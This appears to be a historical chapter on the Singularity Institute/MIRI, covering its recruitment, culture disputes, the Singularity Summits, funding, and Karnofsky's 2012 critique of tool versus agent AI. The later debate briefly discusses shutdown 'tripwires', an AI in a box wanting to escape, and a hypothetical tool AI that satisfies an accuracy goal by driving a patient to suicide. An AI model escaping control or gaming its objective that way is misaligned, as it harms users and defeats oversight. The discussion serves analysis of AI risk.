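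In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous donor described having read MIRI's papers and checked some facts, but called this largely "sanity-checking", since conversations on LessWrong had already settled the matter. MIRI chose to publish this account, so it may not be typical, though it agrees with the survey.

Direct appeals did much worse. In 2013 MIRI staff gave six talks for general audiences, and Muehlhauser recalled that they reached about 200 people in all. He knew of donations from only one of the talks, at the Effective Altruism Summit, where the audience already shared many of the assumptions. MIRI concluded that it should usually send new contacts to effective altruism or the rationalist community first, and not press them for money straight away. By then it had sold the Singularity Summit, its largest event for attracting newcomers.

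### From reader to researcher

The Institute ran a summer intern programme from June 2008, and in 2009 it began inviting Visiting Fellows to stay for several weeks and work on Friendly AI or rationality. Anna Salamon asked applicants for only a quick email at first in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. The Institute paid for room, board and, if needed, airfare, but offered no stipend. Many of the fellows had first come across the Institute through LessWrong.

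The informality may have been deliberate. An earlier description of the programmers the Institute wanted had suggested that even the best in the world might not be good enough. One reader complained that it smacked of "only the cool kids can play with us". The Institute also knew of capable people who had not written to it because they doubted they were good enough.

The Institute was slow to turn readers into researchers. Yudkowsky had spent several years writing on the blogs, partly to recruit a team, and at least one reader objected that the blogs had not yet produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) asked what the Institute was doing, the answer included two books on rationality that Yudkowsky was writing.

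The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) took over much of the teaching. It developed inside the Institute during 2012, first as the "Rationality Group", and by 2013 was a separate organisation with its own finances. Some donors who had supported the Institute for its rationality work moved to CFAR, as both organisations had planned. CFAR ran workshops that taught people practical techniques for noticing and changing their habits of thought. It also helped run a summer fellows programme for MIRI, and so continued to help bring people into AI research. In 2021 Salamon, who had led CFAR, accepted a rough estimate that about 60% of its work from around 2018 to 2020 had amounted to finding people for MIRI to hire. She said this was no longer true.

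MIRI also began to recruit through the research itself. It held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, and MIRI (2013) described the organisation as having moved "from movement-building to research". Participants worked on open mathematical problems for about a week, which let MIRI see how they thought before offering anyone a job. By early 2014 it had about 10,000 newsletter subscribers, about 40 applicants it considered promising, about 25 past participants who had done well and wanted to return, and three full-time Friendly AI researchers. These figures cover different groups of people, so they don't give a conversion rate.

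Some people took years to go from a recruitment programme to a job at the Institute. Nick Tarleton, one of the first engineers that MIRI (2017) announced, had attended the first summer fellows programme and later become lead architect at a search company. Jessica Taylor was quicker. She finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford with job offers from Google and MIRI, and joined MIRI in 2015 for less money. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) says she was drawn by the importance of the problem and the chance to work with ambitious people who organised their lives around the Sequences. She had thought of some of the same ideas independently.

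### Insularity and deference

An organisation that recruits through one author's writing tends to attract people who admire that author. Outside critics of LessWrong have complained that its culture is insular, with its own jargon and some settled opinions that they think conflict with mainstream science, although some of the same critics praise its best writing. MIRI made this more likely by preferring that new contacts spend time in the community before it asked them for anything.

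Taylor's October 2021 post is the most detailed criticism by a former researcher. She worked at MIRI until 2017, and wrote in response to Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, another ambitious Bay Area group. She alleged that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and that it told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on. She said people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when such AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the date might bring it closer. She also described "debugging", in which people tried to fix one another's ways of thinking. According to her, senior people usually did this to junior ones rather than the reverse, and at CFAR it got mixed up with disputes about who should stay.

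Taylor described people's deference to Yudkowsky, recalling that several had said the world would have had no real chance without him. One person in the community told her that if she doubted AI was close, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging one's own reasoning. She added that Yudkowsky himself would reject that way of settling a question. She also remembered Salamon objecting that Michael Vassar, the Institute's former president, was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor thought Salamon was worried that the community would no longer agree on a leader. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about Vassar's one-sided influence on people's opinions.

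Taylor had a psychotic break in October 2017 and spent one to two weeks in hospital. She wrote in the post that at least three other people in the immediate social circle had been hospitalised, including at least one who had worked at MIRI for a significant time. She believed that the social environment had contributed, but acknowledged that such cases were hard to attribute to either organisation because not all the people were employees. She also said that she had done some of her best research at MIRI and was not sad that she had gone there.

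Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, replied that Taylor had left out the main cause. He alleged that most of those affected had links to a circle around Vassar, by then a critic of MIRI, or to a splinter group, and that people in Vassar's circle encouraged distrust and drug use. He admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Vassar disputed the account. After speaking to him, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses in one part of the community, but that Vassar might not have been central to it. Taylor objected that Alexander was assuming one man could have remarkable power over other people's minds just by talking to them. Nobody in the exchange knew how many people belonged to the circle, so it is impossible to say whether four hospitalisations were more than expected.

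A pseudonymous account described CFAR staff as cut off from outsiders and contemptuous of them. Another former staff member disputed this, saying that it matched "zero percent" of their experience and that their friendships outside the community had grown while they worked there.

The argument took place on LessWrong, where readers vote on posts and comments. *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor 2021) reported that Taylor's post had a score above +200 before Alexander replied, but had dropped to +61 by December, while his comment had risen to +382. Yudkowsky was among those who thought her omission serious enough to be misleading. It is unclear from the votes whether readers were responding to relevant new information or defending the community against a critic. But at first more readers had approved of her criticism than disapproved, which would be surprising in a community that simply deferred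 to its founder.

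## The Singularity Summit and what became of the Singularity name

In addition to the blogs, the Institute had a public conference, the Singularity Summit, which took place every year from 2006 to 2012 and could reach several hundred people at once. The Summit presented both the Institute's warnings and Kurzweil's optimism under the word "Singularity", which both of them used, though by the end the Institute no longer wanted to use it.

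### Stanford, May 2006

The first Summit, a free one-day event, took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, shared a press release that named the host as Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about people and computers. The Institute was one of six co-sponsors, which also included Kurzweil's website and Clarium Capital, the hedge fund of PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel.

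Accounts differ on who started the Summit. The month before the event, the life-extension blog Fight Aging! called the Institute the principal driving force behind it. Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director, wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate because it was a Stanford event, and the blog printed his correction in *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. A year later, in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, Emerson (2007) said that he had created the Summit. SU later credited Kurzweil and Thiel, and MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel together. These claims conflict less than they appear to, since Emerson seems to have done the organising, while Kurzweil was the main attraction, Thiel's fund was a sponsor, and Stanford provided the hall and made the event more respectable.

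The event's publicist counted more than 1,800 filled seats and another 1,000 people on the waiting list, according to Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. No later Summit is known to have drawn as many people, but the Stanford Summit was free, and no later one is known to have been.

The programme gave each speaker a question. Kurzweil's was whether the Singularity would arrive gradually or suddenly, and Bostrom's was whether superintelligence would reduce other existential risks. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had to estimate how likely a network of "superminds" was to eclipse humanity within a few decades. Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, said little about the Singularity and mostly described Stanley, his team's driverless car, which had won a desert race in 2005.

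The clearest opponent was the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who appeared from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. He objected to people who hoped to live for ever, and said that humans had become less happy over the previous fifty years. Not everyone in the audience was a believer either. One blogger in the Fight Aging! roundup noted, with some annoyance, that the loudest applause went to the speakers with "the most reactionary views".

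Hofstadter took the subject seriously but wanted a far more rigorous discussion of it. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a sceptical attendee's blog post, called this Hofstadter's best point, found little "science" in the speakers' ideas, and noted that Drexler looked bored and did not come back after lunch. Another blog post, *seminal singularity and agi events* (2006), complained that the speakers worked in isolation and had no common vocabulary. Yudkowsky's three schools of Singularity thought, presented at the next Summit, were partly an answer to that problem.

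Three days before the Summit, Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nobody on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He suggested James Hughes, a transhumanist who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), as a speaker. Hughes spoke the following year.

### Seven years of Summits

From 2007 the Institute ran the Summit itself, first in the San Francisco Bay Area and then alternately there and in New York.

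| Year | Place and date | Attendance | Ticket | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford, 13 May | over 1,800 | free | Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Thrun, Bostrom, McKibben |
| 2007 | San Francisco, 8–9 September | about 600 | $50 | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Omohundro, Hughes |
| 2008 | San Jose, 25 October | – | – | Vinge, Diamandis, Justin Rattner of Intel |
| 2009 | New York, 3–4 October | over 800 | $498 | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Hanson, Marcus |
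| 2010 | San Francisco, 14–15 August | – | – | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi |
| 2011 | New York, 15–16 October | – | – | Max Tegmark, Tyler Cowen, Thiel |
| 2012 | San Francisco, 13–14 October | – | – | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Melanie Mitchell |

Only round attendance figures exist for the later years. MIRI wrote that the event regularly drew more than 800 people. In December 2012 IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, circulated a description of the Institute that put the usual attendance at about 1,000.

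Emerson explained that the Institute had kept the 2007 ticket at $50, including two lunches and a reception, because it wanted a large audience, and that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars. By 2009, a weekend ticket in New York cost $498, according to Forbes (2009). If everyone had paid full price, tickets would have brought in about $30,000 in 2007 and about $400,000 in 2009. Speakers and guests presumably paid nothing, so the real sums were lower, but by 2009 the Summit had become something that another organisation might want to buy.

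### The programme of 2007

The second Summit, on the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", ran for two days at the Palace of Fine Arts. Thiel opened it. Orban (2007) reported in *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* that Thiel told the audience the twenty-first century would be either far greater or far more terrible than the twentieth, and that they had come to make sure it was greater.

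The keynote speaker was Rodney Brooks, a robotics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of iRobot, who had not been involved with the Singularity Institute before. He said the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783 could not have asked sensible questions about aircraft noise or crowded skies. In his view, Hollywood makes the same mistake when it adds one superintelligent machine to the present world. He expected people to have brain implants and other changes by the time such a machine exists, so there might be no clear line between "us" and "them". *The Panasonic Professor* (goatchurch, 2007), a post on a science-fiction blog, quotes him as stressing that he had said "when", not "if".

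Brooks was more sceptical about how it would happen. According to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), he thought an AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as a person was to accidentally build a Boeing 747 in the back yard. He added that humans might not be clever enough to build an AI. Afterwards, somebody asked him whether it was wise to develop AI for the United States government, which had bought robots from his company. Brooks answered that scientists had faced this question since Leonardo da Vinci and that it was not specific to AI. But he wanted the Geneva Conventions to settle whether a robot may choose its own targets, and he wanted work on that to start at once.

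Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, argued against the idea that progress in general is accelerating, as Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* for the magazine *Reason*. Norvig first showed how badly forecasts can underestimate progress. A 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, set 1,500 years in the future, had a library search engine much weaker than the one Google ran twenty years after the book appeared. But world output, Norvig said, had grown at a fairly steady 1.6% a year for a century (presumably per person), and gains in life expectancy had not sped up either.

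Steady growth of 1.6% a year is still exponential and multiplies output almost fivefold in a hundred years, but the rate itself does not rise. Kurzweil, who joined by video, replied that his forecasts mainly concerned information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products have become. *Reason* illustrated the second point with the price of an early Apple computer, about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, against $1,149 for a new and far more powerful iMac. The reply is only partly right, because American statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s. It also narrows his claim. If acceleration is confined to information technology, he needs a separate argument that it will soon transform everything else. Norvig's figures are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's version, in which nothing needs to speed up until a machine can improve its own design.

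Several speakers were trying to build general AI. Most of them rejected programming every detail in advance, and many wanted to raise a machine like a child. Sam Adams of IBM described a project to build a machine with the abilities of a three-year-old. Goertzel, who became the Institute's director of research that month, planned to release virtual pets into the online world Second Life, where users would teach them. Peter Voss, who ran a company called Adaptive AI, said that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five". Nobody had built such a system by 2017. Kurzweil was more cautious and predicted one before 2030.

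Speakers also spent a good deal of time on the danger. Omohundro presented the argument about AI drives that he published the next year. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, argued that fixed moral rules go out of date, and asked how the Code of Hammurabi would have dealt with the fraud at Enron. He preferred to give machines something like a conscience and to publish their source code, because outside audits help restrain corporations, which he considered superhuman and unfeeling. Yudkowsky made the related point that an AI built with the values of the ancient Greeks would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery. Much the same worry had led him to propose extrapolating people's wishes instead of writing down their present ones.

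In the abstract of his talk, *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (2007), Hughes wrote that self-willed machine minds beyond the human level were very likely within fifty years. At the Summit he suggested that, if AIs are as dangerous as nuclear weapons, perhaps only governments should own them. Bailey objected that governments had killed most of the people who died by violence in the twentieth century, and that somebody would build AIs in secret anyway. Bailey concluded that everyone should support the Institute's efforts to create a friendly AI first.

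Corwin found the audience "smart, civilized, and serious", and concluded that an intelligence explosion was at least worth a few people's time. Other accounts were more reserved. The *San Francisco Chronicle*, in a preview reprinted by Chess Daily News as *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, noted that long-promised AI had never appeared. It expected more than 700 scientists and technology leaders to attend, about 100 more than *Reason* reported there. One attendee's main impression, in *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), was that Norvig preferred steady improvement to long-shot bets.

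### How far sceptics had the floor

The *Chronicle* had also previewed the first Summit in an article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, in which Yudkowsky said that superintelligence could turn out very good or very bad. This framing suited newspapers, and coverage grew. The Institute eventually listed *Wired*, *Scientific American* and *The New York Times* among the media that had reported on the Summit, and *TIME* discussed the 2010 event in a cover story.

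Sceptics spoke at most of these conferences. In 2008 the science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil. In 2009 Kurzweil devoted a talk to his critics, and Gary Marcus spoke about the weaknesses of the human mind. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that innovation had stagnated, and then debated Michael Vassar, the Institute's president. In 2012 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke about AI and "the barrier of meaning". This is a fair record for an advocacy organisation, but the sceptics mostly doubted the predicted dates or mechanism of the Singularity. The Institute chose the speakers, and fewer of them thought that nobody should build smarter-than-human machines or that governments should control them.

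The audience did not always come away with the Institute's concern either. In 2009 Thiel asked people to choose the greatest of seven threats, among them bioterrorism, unfriendly robots, a totalitarian world state, and the Singularity not happening soon enough. IEET's *Singularity Summit Coverage* describes its writer seriously raising a hand for the last of these. A blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal often critical of transhumanism, dismissed Kurzweil's remarks as boilerplate and thought the philosopher David Chalmers gave by far the best talk of the first day, because he went straight to the question of whether the Singularity would happen at all.

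The summit's topics also broadened. In 2007 nearly every talk dealt with AI or its consequences. By 2010 the programme included talks on regenerating mice and animal intelligence, and one by the magician James Randi on scientific consensus, although Hassabis and Legg, who founded DeepMind that year, also spoke. MIRI lists 17 recordings from 2012, and fewer than half have titles about machine intelligence. The others range from personal genomics to Steven Pinker's history of violence. That programme was already close to what SU taught.

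### Selling the conference and the name

The name had been causing trouble for years. In April 2006 Kip Werking, a commenter on Fight Aging!, quoted the Institute's website, where its stated purpose was "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". He asked how this fitted with its staff's claim to be horribly afraid of the event. Emerson admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date, and suggested that replacing the word "singularity" with "Friendly AI" might make the Institute's purpose clearer.

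SU's public launch in 2009 made matters worse, because there were now two Californian organisations called Singularity something, with Kurzweil prominent at the events of both. They settled it by a sale. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought three things:

- the Singularity Summit;
- the Singularity Institute brand;
- the web address singularity.org.

The Institute would carry on under a new name, and would help produce the Summit in some later years. Neither side announced a price.

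Luke Muehlhauser gave the Institute's two reasons in the release. The word "Singularity" had taken on a broader meaning since 2000, and a new name would end the confusion between the organisations. The money would also help the Institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute wrote that it had concentrated on building a movement for twelve years, and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". It thought its community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if it could pay them. Most of the proceeds would therefore go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" rather than towards daily running costs.

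The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on 30 January 2013. Michael Anissimov, who had handled its media work and much of its public advocacy, left the same month.

Supporters disagreed about the sale. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the commentator Joshua Fox praised it for letting the organisation concentrate on AI safety. Others feared that SU's wider programme would dilute the Summit's emphasis on long-term thinking. The announcement gave some grounds for this fear, since SU planned to organise an expanded Summit around its own eight subjects, which included energy, medicine and design as well as "AI and Robotics". The *Timeline* describes EA Global, the conference series of the effective altruism movement, as eventually taking up the Summit's old themes.

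MIRI reached fewer people without the Summit, since a single Summit had drawn several times as many people as the 200 or so who heard its staff's general talks in 2013. The loss of support may have been smaller, because the Summit could have been the first contact for at most about ten of the 35 large donors in MIRI's survey. But that count leaves out people who had already read the blogs and gave only after meeting the staff in person, and a conference may have mattered a good deal to them.

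### The Summit under Singularity University

The joint Summits seem never to have taken place. MIRI continued to describe the conference as an annual event it produced with SU, but the recordings listed alongside that description stop at 2012.

SU instead turned the Summit into a format that it could repeat in many countries, usually with a local partner. It held a European summit in Budapest in November 2013 and one for New Zealand in Christchurch in 2016. The subject was now technology in general and what businesses and governments should do about it. The brand was still in use more than a decade after the sale. Madrid had a Singularity Summit in November 2024, and there were others in South Africa, Brazil and India in 2024 and 2025. The audience in India included 120 students of engineering, management and computing, who heard about AI, robotics and biotechnology. (The partners also paid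 SU for its name, which made the summits part of a franchise business.)

A visitor to one of these events would have met Kurzweil's meaning of the word. Yudkowsky's had left with the Institute.

### Goertzel and the other Singularity

Ben Goertzel kept using the word "Singularity" and remained optimistic about it. At the 2007 Summit he gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", which put the event in 2016. He planned to get there through OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI, which began in July 2008 with support from the Institute and his own company, Novamente. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for eleven OpenCog interns that year.

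OpenCog stores knowledge in one large network of linked items. Separate programs for logical inference, learning procedures and directing attention all read and change that network. Goertzel theorised that when one method got stuck on a problem, another's partial results would help it continue, so that together the methods could do what none could do alone. OpenCog remained central to his work at the Institute until 2010, when he publicly objected to the Institute's "Scary Idea". Researchers used the software for years afterwards, but it did not produce a general intelligence in 2016 or later.

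He had more lasting success in bringing together people with the same ambition. On 20 and 21 May 2006, a week after the Stanford Summit, his Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute held a workshop near Washington, D.C., which led to an annual research conference on AGI from 2008. The Summit sold tickets to the public, while at the conference researchers presented papers to one another, at a time when most of the field avoided the subject of general intelligence. The Singularity Institute kept up its connection with the conference. The 2012 meeting in Oxford had a special track on the effects of AGI, and there the Institute gave a $1,000 prize for the best paper on safe designs or goals to Bill Hibbard, who had attacked its guidelines in 2003 and its choice of speakers in 2006. It also made him a research associate.

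In 2017 Goertzel founded SingularityNET with several partners, including the robot maker David Hanson, another Summit speaker. It is a marketplace for AI programs. Developers sell services on it, and customers pay in SingularityNET's own crypto token. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, records the payments. Programs can also buy services from one another. For instance, a program summarising a French video could pay a second program to transcribe it and a third to translate the text.

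Goertzel wanted to stop a few large companies or governments from controlling advanced AI, and he hoped that a general intelligence might emerge from many specialised programs working together. His view was closer to Robin Hanson's than to Yudkowsky's, since Hanson had also expected AI projects to progress by trading with one another. However, Yudkowsky had proposed a similar plan in January 2000, in which outside companies would add modules to a shared AI.

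SingularityNET raised about $36 million in roughly a minute by selling tokens in December 2017. The tokens lost most of their value during 2018. Neither fact is much evidence about the marketplace, because people can buy tokens to resell at a profit without wanting any AI services. Few people foresaw in 2017 that a handful of companies would build large models that could each transcribe, translate and summarise. These models give customers less reason to combine services from separate sellers. SingularityNET also funded Hyperon, a new version of OpenCog.

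In March 2024 SingularityNET announced the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with two other crypto projects, Fetch.ai, which makes software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. The three stayed separate organisations but agreed to merge their tokens, and the exchange began that July. Holders of SingularityNET's token received about 0.433 of a Fetch.ai token for each one they held. Goertzel led the alliance, which presented itself as a decentralised rival to the big AI companies. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025, while SingularityNET and Fetch.ai stayed. Ocean Protocol and Fetch.ai then quarrelled in public over the sale of converted tokens.

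## Who paid for the Institute and how outsiders assessed it

The Institute had almost nothing to sell except Summit tickets, so it depended on donations. Its donors had to accept an unusual argument about machines that did not yet exist, and they had few ways to check whether the people making the argument were good at their work. Professional assessors had the same difficulty, and the most thorough of them gave MIRI money despite remaining unconvinced by its main research.

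### Patrons, a foundation and cryptocurrency

After the Atkinses' first funding, the Institute began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. The sums were small for several years. In *SIAI*, a LessWrong user went through the early tax filings and worked out that the Institute had about $32,450 at the end of 2004 and about $165,000 a year later. (The filings contained two errors, of about $5 and about $70,000, but later filings had the expected balances, so no money seems to have been missing.)

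Peter Thiel became the Institute's best-known patron. For two months from 20 December 2005 he matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and he joined the board of advisers six days before the challenge ended. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, this began many years of support. If other donors gave enough to reach the limit, the challenge would raise $200,000, half of it from Thiel. The other half would be some evidence of wider support, although it is unclear how many of the smaller donors would have given anyway. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, and Edwin Evans made a similar offer of up to $125,000 in the winter of 2010–2011.

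Much larger sums came after the Institute had changed its name and turned to research. In September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, the largest grant MIRI had received and its second-largest contribution of any kind. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, on grants.

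| Date | Source | Amount and terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | First funding |
| December 2005 – February 2006 | Peter Thiel | Up to $100,000, matching other donors |
| December 2010 – January 2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Up to $125,000, matching other donors |
| 2016 | Blake Borgeson | $300,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 for one year |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin and others | Gifts in cryptocurrency |
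| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 over three years |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $150,000 for retraining programmers |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7.7 million over two years |
| 2021 | Buterin and others | Gifts in cryptocurrency |

Open Philanthropy's five grants to MIRI total about $14.75 million. Spread evenly over their terms, the 2017 and 2019 grants together supplied about $2.6 million a year from early 2019, before the 2020 grant added to them. MIRI's total income in 2015 was $1.6 million, according to Open Philanthropy. Nearly all the money behind the grants came from one couple, though people often describe it as support from the effective altruism movement. The couple was much richer than the few patrons MIRI had relied on before, and Open Philanthropy's staff asked harder questions than those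 patrons had.

The cryptocurrency gifts were less predictable because they depended on when the holders were rich. They surged in 2017 and 2021, both boom years for cryptocurrency, and Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave both times.

Both of these sources had shrunk by 2024. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* show that MIRI took in $1.53 million that year and spent $6.51 million. Its $16.5 million in assets, minus $1.25 million in liabilities, could cover a shortfall of that size for about three years. Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant was meant to last only until 2022, so much of this reserve probably came from the 2021 gifts.

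### Karnofsky looks at the Institute

Holden Karnofsky had worked at a hedge fund before he co-founded GiveWell, which at first concentrated on areas such as international aid. People kept asking him to evaluate the Institute. He thought that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion (GiveWell 2010). But he didn't think the Institute gave donors a strong opportunity to do good.

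In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff and asked for a list of everything they were doing. GiveWell's notes begin with Michael Vassar's idea for a panel of recognised experts who would make sense of the research on popular but confusing topics such as nutrition. Karnofsky questioned what this had to do with AI. That spring he also debated the Institute's work with Tallinn. In the transcript that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave unexpectedly. Karnofsky objected that nobody knew what such an AI would be like. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

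In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his full case against recommending the Institute in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. GiveWell would not recommend the Institute, though he took sole responsibility for the arguments. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones that the Institute had never clearly answered. Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky wrote fewer than 14,000.

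### Would a proof be enough?

Karnofsky began with a scenario close to what the Institute hoped for, in which it had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument, checked by a hundred of the world's best-qualified people, that the machine's goals were Friendly. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if the Institute then switched the machine on.

He saw several ways for this to go wrong:

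- The proof could contain a mistake.
- The proof could be valid but use a definition of safety that fails to capture what the programmers meant.
- The definition could capture what they meant, and their values could turn out to be disastrous in a way nobody foresaw.
- The goals could be fine but the machine's picture of the world could be flawed, and the flaw might not show until the machine had already changed a great deal.

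Karnofsky borrowed a comparison from Wei Dai, a LessWrong commenter. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that their systems are secure, but they still make the first two kinds of mistake. Proving an AI Friendly looks harder, and there would be no decades of practice. Karnofsky's argument rested on his belief that complicated plans usually fail if nobody can test and correct them along the way.

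Yudkowsky was glad that somebody appreciated how hard the problem was, but he asked how Karnofsky could know the 90% figure. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so, and that the number of traps is limited. He asked what Karnofsky knew that a hundred intelligent experts would all miss. Yudkowsky also denied that his reason for wanting proofs was that they guarantee safety. He thought an AI proven to keep its goals while rewriting itself might work, but that failure was certain without any proofs. Most of the safety, in his view, had to come from proving the right thing.

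Yudkowsky was right that the 90% figure was little more than a hunch, and Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for it. But Yudkowsky gave no reason to think that the chance of disaster was low, and he made it sound high in his own writings. An organisation that asks for money to attempt something this dangerous needs to show that it could succeed, even if nobody can prove that it would fail.

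### Tools and agents

Karnofsky thought there was something safer to build. Google Maps considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a "tool". An "agent" makes the same calculation but then carries out the best action itself. The two differ only in the last step:

| | First step | Second step |
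|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calculate which action would maximise some quantity, using existing data | Display the action, its expected results and the alternatives |
| Agent | The same calculation | Carry out the action |

He pointed out that nearly all software can run as a tool, and he expected the same of general AI. Such a tool could help people solve the Friendly AI problem, and it would let them test a proposed set of goals before giving them to an agent. The Institute seemed to assume that any advanced AI would be an agent, so he concluded that it was encouraging the more dangerous design. He thought that if the Institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

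A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no aims, and so no reason to deceive anyone. This distinguishes his idea from the older one of keeping an AI in a box, since the AI in Yudkowsky's box experiments had its own aims and wanted to get out.

Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that an AI must improve itself to become very capable, and would become an agent in the process. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and then stop. The second was that the tool would have to act to gather data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend what else people should collect. The third was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He accepted that they might, but said they would be ignoring ordinary caution, and he saw no reason to expect them to stop and apply a theory of Friendliness. He thought preventing this would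 take security measures rather than theory.

Yudkowsky replied that the idea sounds simple only because it is stated in English. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the result of each and reports the best. No computer can do that for a hard problem, and even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can predict the result of every move exactly. It took fifteen years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that does better than people at problems like this has to invent its own methods.

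Its users could not easily check the results either. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm this by reading the sequence. If the designers also require the machine to leave its users with accurate beliefs, it can meet that requirement in harmful ways. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine tells him that he will soon die whatever he does. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

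Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same specialists as a safe agent. He also didn't think the Institute had been negligent in not discussing the idea, since Good, Vinge and several founders of AI research had not seen it as the obvious answer either. Much software also acts on its own, such as the systems that adjust a car's fuel mixture and the trading programs that buy and sell far too fast for anyone to approve each order.

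Karnofsky doubted that advanced software had to be so opaque. He and Yudkowsky argued about the program that won a million-dollar contest to predict which films Netflix customers would like. Yudkowsky pointed out that it blended 107 algorithms, so even its predictions would be hard to explain, though it was far simpler than a brain. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended a film, because otherwise they could not have improved it.

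Yudkowsky's examples show that a tool can be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent, which he did not quite claim. Muehlhauser's shorter reply seems more relevant to what donors should do. He argued that people have strong incentives to build agents, so even if the first six teams carefully built tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. AI companies have in fact moved towards agents by giving the ability to act to systems that mostly answered questions. But Karnofsky's point about people in a hurry applies here too, since a theory of Friendliness only helps if the seventh team uses it.

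### How much had to go right

Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario needed too many things to happen in a particular way. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that any earlier theory would be useless. Or developers might find they could not separate intelligence from good behaviour. Programmers had judged the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, by whether it helped people, so something like Friendliness might come with success. He thought there was more than a 90% chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

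Karnofsky put the chance that the theory would matter below 10%, and the chance that it would work if it mattered also below 10%. He did not combine these estimates, but multiplying them gives a chance below 1% that the theory would both matter and work.

Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify funding the Institute. A one-in-a-million chance of saving seven billion people is worth 7,000 lives on average, which few charities could match. Karnofsky thought this was a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger can demand your wallet by naming high enough stakes. Yudkowsky and Vassar did not accept the argument either. The Institute held that its chance of making a large difference was not tiny, so the dispute was again about how good its arguments and its people were.

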